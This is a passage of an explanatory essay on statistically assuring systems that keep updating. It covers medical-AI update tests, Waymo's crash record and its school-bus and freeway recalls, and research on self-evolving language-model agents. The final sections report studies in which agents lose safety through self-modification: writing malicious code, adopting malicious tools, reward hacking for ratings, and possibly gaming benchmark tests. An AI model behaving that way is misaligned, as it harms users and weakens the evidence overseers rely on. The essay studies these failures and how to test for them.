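Even with the right comparison, a test sometimes accepts an update it should have rejected. A conventional test allows up to a 5% chance of this error. If a maker proposed 100 updates, each just bad enough to be unacceptable, and the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The maker can instead set a budget for the device's whole life. Let d₁ be the chance of wrongly accepting the first update, d₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Then

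chance of any wrong acceptance ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + … = d

This holds because adding the tests' separate chances of a mistake counts cases with two mistakes twice, so the sum is never less than the chance of at least one mistake, even if the tests are not independent. To keep that chance within 5% over 100 updates, the maker could allow each test a 0.05% chance of error, or 1 in 2,000.

Such strict tests need more patients. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, and an update must show that its own sensitivity is above 75%. The maker wants an 80% chance of passing if the update is really as good as the old version. By a standard approximation, the numbers are as follows, with new patients for every test:

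| Updates over the device's life | Error allowed per test | Limit on the chance of any wrong acceptance | Patients with the disease per test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | No useful limit | 440 | 44,000 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5% | 1,240 | 124,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 840 | 8,400 |

Keeping the lifetime risk at 5% nearly triples the number of patients per test. For a rare disease, testing on 124,000 patients would be infeasible. Fibresolve's test, for example, had 83 patients with IPF. Updating less often reduces the number of patients needed far more than loosening the tests does, since ten large updates need about a fifteenth as many patients as a hundred small ones.

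If the maker doesn't know how many updates there will be, it can give each test half of the remaining error allowance: 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but the tenth test could allow an error chance of only about 1 in 20,000, so almost no update would pass without a very large test.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by letting the budget recover. In their simulations, the policy with a fixed limit allows an average of at most 0.2 bad acceptances in any window of 15 time steps. Each test uses some of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is outside the window. This is practical, but it isn't a lifetime guarantee, since the limit permits slightly more than one bad acceptance on average over 100 steps.

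The other policy returns some of the budget when a version is proven better than the best one so far. Without the proof requirement, a maker could gain unlimited budget by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

Comparing an update with every earlier version uses up the budget no faster than a single comparison. The maker compares it with the oldest version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can get through only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so the chance of approving one is no greater than with a single test.

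Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither of these policies can control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest a possible solution in which experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and automatic tests check the updates in between.

### Testing on the same patients again

Given these numbers, a maker will be tempted to reuse its test patients. Doing so gradually makes the test results unreliable, and the error budget depends on each result being reliable.

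For example, suppose a maker tests 100 versions of a model on the same 300 patients. Each version has a true accuracy of 80%, and chance determines which patients it gets wrong. The scores will vary by a few points, and the best will be about 86%. If the maker releases that version, its accuracy on new patients will still be 80%. If all 100 versions had a true accuracy of only 75%, the best would still score about 81%, so it would seem slightly better than an existing model with 80% accuracy when it was actually 5 points worse.

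This can happen without dishonesty. Engineers who see that a version did badly on older patients will work on that weakness, and the next version will suit the older patients in the test set a little better. The test records gradually come to act as training data, even if the model is never trained on them directly.

Fibresolve's second version had much less opportunity for this, because Imvaria trained it on other patients and reports testing a single planned change. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation. Imvaria already knew how version 1 performed on these 300 patients when it presented version 2. One reuse is probably not a serious problem, but a tenth version that passed on the same patients would deserve much less trust. The scans would also be even more outdated.

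Imvaria had good reason to run both versions on the same patients. With only 83 IPF cases, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity was about 5 points. It would have been about 15 points if each version had been tested on a separate group of 83, because the groups themselves would have differed. But a maker can get the same benefit with patients who are new to both versions, by running both on each patient.

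Feng and colleagues require this kind of new data for their guarantees. They also mention methods from machine-learning competitions that can rank a series of entries using one test set, but these methods cannot evaluate an update that uses a measurement missing from the old records. Fibresolve nearly had this problem. Forced vital capacity was available for 271 of the 300 patients, so the records of the other 29 could be used to test only the original network. If Imvaria had chosen a newer blood test as the extra input, the old records might have been useless.

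## Robotaxi fleets whose software keeps changing

Imvaria had only 83 patients with IPF to test its update on. A robotaxi company has far more evidence, because its cars drive millions of miles a week. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in several US cities. It regularly updates the whole fleet's software, so most of its driving record comes from versions no longer in use.

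### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a car fails at a rate of R per mile, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ, which for a small R is almost exactly e^(−Rn). To claim with confidence C that the rate is below R, an engineer needs a distance so long that a car with rate R would have only a 1 − C chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C gives

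n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the distance is three divided by the rate.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the formula gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. By a standard approximation, a car whose true death rate is 20% below the human one would need more than 10 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is better. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

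Testing is impractical for verifying stricter limits. For the most critical functions on an airliner, engineers commonly aim for less than one failure per billion hours. Showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, still require far too much testing.

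The formula also applies only if the machine stays the same for the whole distance. Waymo's total rose from about 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271 million at the end of June, roughly 4 million a week. At that pace, a single version would need about 70 weeks to cover 275 million miles. In 2025, Waymo released one version on 20 August and another on 5 November, 11 weeks later. At the 2026 pace, the fleet would drive about 44 million miles in that time. If nobody died, this would show only that the death rate was below 6.8 per 100 million miles, about six times the human rate.

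### Carrying evidence over to a new version

An assessor who restarts the count at every update throws away useful evidence, but one who ignores the update has to assume that nothing got worse. A group centred on City, University of London has looked for a defensible position between the two. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) analyses the case in which people believe the new version is better but cannot be certain.

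*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles and finds that limited prior knowledge can still support useful claims. Bayesian methods treat an assessor's degree of belief as a probability and update it as evidence arrives. A normal Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

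A small example with invented figures shows how much evidence carries over. The limit is one serious failure per 10 million miles.

1. After long experience with the old version, the assessors are 95% sure that it fails at most once per 100 million miles, ten times better than the limit.
2. They are 90% sure that the new version is at least as good as the old one.
3. In the worst case, the 5% doubt and the 10% doubt never overlap. The assessors can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new version also fails at most once per 100 million miles.
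4. For the other 15%, they assume that the new version's rate is just above the limit, because a fault of that frequency is the hardest unacceptable fault to expose.

The new version then drives 10 million miles without a serious failure. A good version has a 90% chance of doing this, and a version at the limit has a 37% chance. Weighting these chances by 85% and 15% gives 0.769 and 0.055, so confidence in the new version rises to 0.769 ÷ (0.769 + 0.055), or 93%. Confidence reaches 95% after about 13 million miles. The formula in the previous section, which uses no prior evidence, would require 30 million miles.

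The saving depends heavily on the second belief:

| Belief that the new version is at least as good | Lowest starting confidence | Failure-free miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 13 million |
| 75% | 70% | 23 million |
| 60% | 55% | 30 million |

If the maker is only 60% confident that the new version is at least as good as the old one, the old version's record is almost no help. The maker therefore needs evidence for that confidence, such as the share of its past updates that made something worse. It should also be less confident when the old version's record is excellent, because an excellent version is hard to match. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, derive confidence bounds for a new system from such claims and the failure-free operation of both the old and new systems.

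Even an assessor who is certain that a new version is better than the old one cannot assume that the same failure-free mileage would remove as much doubt about it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old version has a fault that causes a serious failure every million miles on average. If it drove 3 million miles without a serious failure, that chance would fall to about 0.6%. Now suppose an update makes these failures five times rarer. The new version is certainly no worse, but a serious failure every 5 million miles still breaks the limit, and the fault is harder to find. After the new version drives 3 million miles without a serious failure, the chance that it has the fault is still almost 6%.

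### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who caused it.

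| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on very few crashes. The published figures imply that Waymo's cars were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. With 3 observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, ignoring any error in the benchmark. For injuries of any severity, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the interval for the reduction is narrower, from about 79% to 85%.

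The benefit also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury total. They include crashes in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind, which the robotaxi can do less to prevent.

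Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that US regulators require from every operator of driverless cars. It publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its researchers also published the method in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. In its own summary of that paper, Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians and 96% at intersections.

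An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller benefit. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in one of them, Austin. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be right, because the institute also counted less serious crashes and studied an earlier period.

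### Deaths and the current version

Waymo's 271 million miles don't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, even though the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure requires that no deaths occur over those miles, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so one or two deaths more or fewer would change the conclusion.

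The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but it leaves out crashes that only a robotaxi would have.

We can conclude even less from the record about the software now in the cars. Waymo pools the results from all its versions because each has driven too few miles to assess separately. A bad version could easily go unnoticed in the total. If the newest version had driven 10 million miles with three times the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have been in about 20 such crashes instead of 7. The fleet's total would have risen from 183 to about 196, and the published reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

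Comparing successive publications reveals a little about recent software. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% in serious-injury, airbag and injury crashes up to the end of March. With three more months of data, the figures were 95%, 82% and 82%, so the miles driven that spring cannot have been much more dangerous, on average, than earlier ones. But several software versions may have been in use during those three months, and there are no such data for a version released last week.

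Waymo uses an acceptance test to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It evaluates each candidate against criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation, and supports the decision with an assurance case. The crash record later serves as a check on this process. This division of work is reasonable, and it means the quality of the acceptance test matters more than the number of miles driven.

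### The cars that passed stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after slowing or stopping.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the cause. The software had long included a feature that stops the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and it moved on to get out of the way. The fault came from combining the old feature with the new predictions,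 neither of which was obviously dangerous by itself.

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. The public learned of the problem from a video of an incident in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo first said that the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to Claims Journal (2025). Later that month, Waymo's engineers investigated the rising number of such events and identified the fault in the software.

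On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The correction stops the car from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. The release also included other improvements around school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, when every affected car already had the correction.

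In an ordinary recall, owners have to bring their cars in for repair, and some never do. A fleet owner who can update every car remotely avoids this problem. But remote updates had also delivered the school-bus fault to every car within weeks. Makers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few cars first, although they would have been slow to find the school-bus fault this way. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks. With the update on only 5% of the fleet, there would have been about one citation every 12 weeks. Finding such a rare fault before full release requires simulated encounters with school buses, or a monitor that flags every car that moves while a stop arm is out.

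### After the fix

The violations continued. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district counted 19 in the autumn term and complained that five occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars without the correction, since the update took until 17 November. The delay cannot explain another violation on 1 December, reported by CBT News.

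The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off its buses. Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Stopping would have made the service less available for a few hours a day, but it would have worked even if Waymo had misdiagnosed the fault.

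NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a case from 12 January 2026 with a different cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November correction could have worked as intended and still not prevented this, because the remote agent made the mistake.

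On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. The agency found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

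The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the fleet has driven for much longer since. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 11 in the next seven months of school, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The problem is known to have recurred after the remedy was complete. If a tolerance had been stated in advance, such as a maximum number of violations per 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, both sides could have determined whether the fix was good enough.

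The school-bus incidents in the recall caused no collisions, so none of this appears in the crash statistics. The assessors' belief in the Bayesian example that the new version is no worse therefore has to hold for each hazard separately. An assessor could reasonably have believed that the August 2025 release was better overall and still have been wrong about school buses.

### Closed freeways, floods and new cities

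Freeway construction zones led to a similar sequence. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars whose software did not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) describes the incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix that preceded the recall. Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that in November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", after three of them drove into closed construction zones in Burlingame.

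This time Waymo stopped all its freeway driving in the United States. It filed a new recall on 19 November while it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Restricting where the cars drive is cruder than a software update, but it takes effect immediately, even if engineers have not yet found the cause.

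A second recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A car followed an officer's directions, then collided with another vehicle after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the fleet to address this on 6 November.

Moving to a new city is like a software update, except that the world changes instead of the software. The record so far is encouraging. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. But there is little evidence from Atlanta, the newest area. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes there, over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

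None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. During heavy rain in San Antonio in April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, the software had recognised that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down. Waymo removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service area while it worked on a fix. HeadTopics also reports that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stalled at dark traffic lights and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars.

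A company can limit the risk by expanding in steps. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) examines how past safe operation can support confidence in future safety when direct proof of a very low accident rate is impractical. For example, an assessor might think there is an even chance that the cars are practically free of a certain kind of failure, and have no idea how often it would happen otherwise. After 100 million miles without this failure, the chance that it will happen in the next 10 million is at most 2.6%, whatever failure rate the assessor assumes if the cars are prone to it. Each safe stage then justifies a somewhat larger one. However, the calculation requires the next miles to resemble the previous ones, so a hundred million miles in Phoenix would provide little evidence about driving in a northern city's first snowfall.

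### Objections to the comparison

Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. If that estimate is too high, the human benchmark is too easy to beat. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons do not use the correction.

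The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars, but a passenger may want to know whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The closest evidence is a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, which covered 25 million miles. It compared the robotaxis with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which excludes old cars but not drunk or distracted drivers. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

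Another dispute is about the mix of roads. Robotaxis often drive in dense areas with high crash rates, because customers want to go there, while a city's average crash rate includes quiet suburbs. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than other cars, the comparison understates how safe they are. The exclusion of freeways is more important, because the incidents that led to the California ban happened on roads the published comparison does not cover.

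Some critics also doubt that the cars deserve credit for a record that depends partly on people. Waymo answers that its remote agents only supply information when a car requests it, and that an outside audit found the arrangement consistent with good industry practice. This is a fair reply for the crash statistics, because they measure the cars and agents together, and passengers are exposed to both. But it makes the agents part of the machine that Waymo claims is dependable. If the company changes their training, the questions on their screens or the number of cars each supports, the earlier miles become weaker evidence, as they do after a software update.

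## Software agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and code

Waymo's engineers write and test each release before the cars receive it, but some software agents make their own changes. A language-model agent consists of a large language model, which selects the next action, and ordinary software that carries it out, for example by running code or clicking on a web page. The agent can change almost any part of itself, often without anyone reviewing the change first.

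### Four paths of change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, sort these changes into four paths:

- **Model weights:** the agent trains its own language model. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model writes coding problems for itself, tries to solve them and learns from the results.
- **Memory:** the agent saves notes on past tasks and rereads the relevant ones. A customer service agent might note that customers who received refunds gave high ratings.
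- **Tools:** the agent writes a small program, such as one that unpacks compressed files, and keeps it for later tasks. It may also adopt programs it finds on the internet.
- **Workflow:** the agent rearranges the steps it follows. It might start by answering each question directly and end up writing three drafts and picking one.

Only the first path changes the model itself, so a maker who tracked only the model's version number would miss changes made through the other three.

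Information can also become more powerful as it moves between these parts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, gives the example of an instruction to choose the fastest option even if it costs more. On a web page, this is just text from a stranger. If the agent saves it as a user's preference, it affects that user's later tasks. If the agent saves it as a workflow rule, it affects many tasks, and in a shopping tool's settings it makes the tool spend money. Chen and colleagues argue that permission to store something should not count as permission to act on it. They add that a change's success on one task is evidence that it was useful there, but does not justify applying it everywhere.

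### Safety before and after evolution

Shao and colleagues call it misevolution when an agent's self-improvement leads to harmful behaviour. They looked for it on all four paths.

To study changes to model weights, the researchers tested four Absolute Zero models with 7 or 14 billion parameters on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell in all four, for example from 64.0% to 59.5% in the smaller general-purpose model. A drop of that size on 400 requests could be chance, but all four models also got worse on two other sets of requests, one with more than 21,000. The two coding models refused far fewer requests to write malicious software, with refusal rates falling from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. When the researchers repeated the training and measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, it declined gradually.

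SEAgent also changes its weights. It learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. On 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, its unsafe completion rate, the share of cases in which it carried out the unsafe action, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The margin of error for the difference is about 12 points, so the rise is probably real. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, and stayed at zero on social media, but each category had only about 14 cases, too few to support conclusions about any one of them.

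Part of the rise could reflect skill, because an agent that is better at using a computer can also complete more harmful tasks. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But the agent also tried to do unsafe things more often in most categories, whether or not it succeeded. After training, it carried out some harmful requests that it had explicitly refused before.

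The memory experiment used a coding agent with a similar name, SE-Agent, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 programming problems over three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the saved strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted.

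In another memory experiment, the researchers wrote misleading records for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The records showed that some shortcut had earned high ratings in the past. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the records, but with them, unsafe responses in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, a medical agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Taking such shortcuts is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what people wanted.

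Since the researchers wrote these records themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often agents mislead themselves. They did see an agent do so in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. It behaved safely until some time between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the next check, its safety had collapsed. Regular tests could reveal the gradual decline in the Absolute Zero models, but they would have shown no trend before this collapse.

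To test how agents create and reuse tools, the researchers gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents running on eight models. In each pair, a harmless task led the agent to write a tool, and a similar task then let it reuse the tool where security mattered. For instance, the agent might write a program to unpack archives and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The tool itself had a weakness in 34.5% of the second tasks, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. A security scan of every new tool would therefore miss nearly half of these failures.

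The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused 0.3%. The two tool experiments show that agents handle tools carelessly, but neither compared an agent with its earlier self, so they don't show whether agents became more careless over time.

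The workflow test used AFlow, a system that repeatedly revises the steps an agent follows and keeps what works. After 20 revisions, the agent's accuracy on a set of coding problems had risen from 81.6% to 93.3%. But its refusal rate for malicious code had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow looked harmless, since it only produced three answers independently and then chose one. In one case, though, it rejected an answer that only simulated contact with an attacker's server and chose one that actually contacted it.

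A rough calculation shows how such a step could remove refusals. If each of the three drafts independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, so a step that selects complete answers over refusals would nearly always have one available. The 4.8% is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be partly a coincidence because drafts from the same model tend to be similar.

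### Attempts at repair

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy on each path. For the weights, they trained the evolved model further on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen to teach safety. On the other paths, they only added instructions telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, to check outside software before adopting it, and to avoid unsafe drafts when choosing among answers.

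| Path | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to adopt malicious software | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

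No remedy brought an evolved agent back to its starting level. The remedy for the weights produced an improvement of 13 requests out of 400, which could be chance. The instruction about memories did not reduce performance, since SE-Agent still solved 60% of 50 programming problems. The instruction about outside software had the largest effect, but the agent still adopted almost a third of the malicious samples. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers recommend, but did not test, a security scan of each new tool and a second check whenever an agent reuses one.

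The causes are less certain than the effects. Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions that an Absolute Zero model had generated for its own training and found nothing harmful in them. They then trained the same starting model to imitate the correct solutions, instead of using reinforcement learning. Its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% under reinforcement learning. They conclude that pressure to perform well on tasks might be a main cause. The comparison shows that the training method matters, but it can't isolate the effect of that pressure because both methods push the model towards solving tasks. They also hypothesize that safety training may be shallow and easily eroded, that agents trust unchecked information and their own past too readily, and that repeated feedback strengthens an existing tendency to pursue goals and please users.

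### Experience from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied the memory path more closely. They let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing simulated household chores, and then gave them harmful ones. The models stayed frozen, and at each step the agent retrieved the three most relevant items from its memory. In the main comparison, which used a memory filled in advance, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks.

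A longer prompt can change how a model behaves, so the researchers ruled this out by replacing the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks each agent carried out, this time with a memory that grew as the agent worked.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
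| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the experience must be responsible. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where experience had made a safe response unsafe. The memories mostly contained instructions for completing tasks, with nothing about when to stop. Such instructions are harmless in most situations but not in all of them. Retrieving more memories made the agent less safe, even though each one was harmless. Safety dropped early and did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps.

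In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly. The agent had been safe before only because its commands did not work. A safety score can therefore fall just because an agent becomes competent, and a high score for an agent whose commands often fail is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

In the same study, the researchers also gave agents 50 harmful tasks along with the harmless ones and controlled what went into memory. Agents became steadily less safe when their memory held records of completed harmful tasks. Storing records of refusals largely prevented this, even when they were mixed with records of completed harmful tasks, but the agents then refused too often and so completed fewer legitimate tasks. A maker therefore needs one limit on harmful compliance and another on needless refusals,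 just as the warehouse arm needs limits on both drops and refused packages.

Evidence that safety improves as an agent evolves is harder to find. Chen and colleagues mention EchoSafe, which stores its reflections in memory and uses them to adapt safety decisions to the situation. They caution that this is not a general guarantee for agents with memory.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in Darwin Gödel Machine*, went further and let a coding agent rewrite its own program. The underlying language model stayed frozen, but the agent could change its instructions, its tools and its way of working. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats these steps:

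1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark test and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of programming tasks, and more if it does well.
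5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent, because a change that looks useless now may lead to a better one later. This is reasonable inside a sandbox, where nobody relies on the weaker versions. It would be a poor rule for updating a machine in use, so a maker who adopted this method would still need an acceptance test before a version leaves the sandbox.

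After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Choosing the best of many versions inflates a score slightly, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points. The system also beat one variant that could not improve the agent making the changes and another that kept no archive. The results are dated, since they came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench tasks were probably in the training data of such models.

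The method assumes that a higher benchmark score means a better agent. If one version learned to pass the tests without repairing the fault, its score would rise, the system would pick it more often as a parent, and its offspring would inherit the behavior. The customer service agent that learned to get high ratings by giving refunds had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the archive or the rule for picking parents. Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The same survey covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces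 its modifications. Chen and colleagues discuss the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves together with the agent. A rising score could then mean that the agent has improved or that the evaluator has become more lenient.

### Proofs and statistical tests

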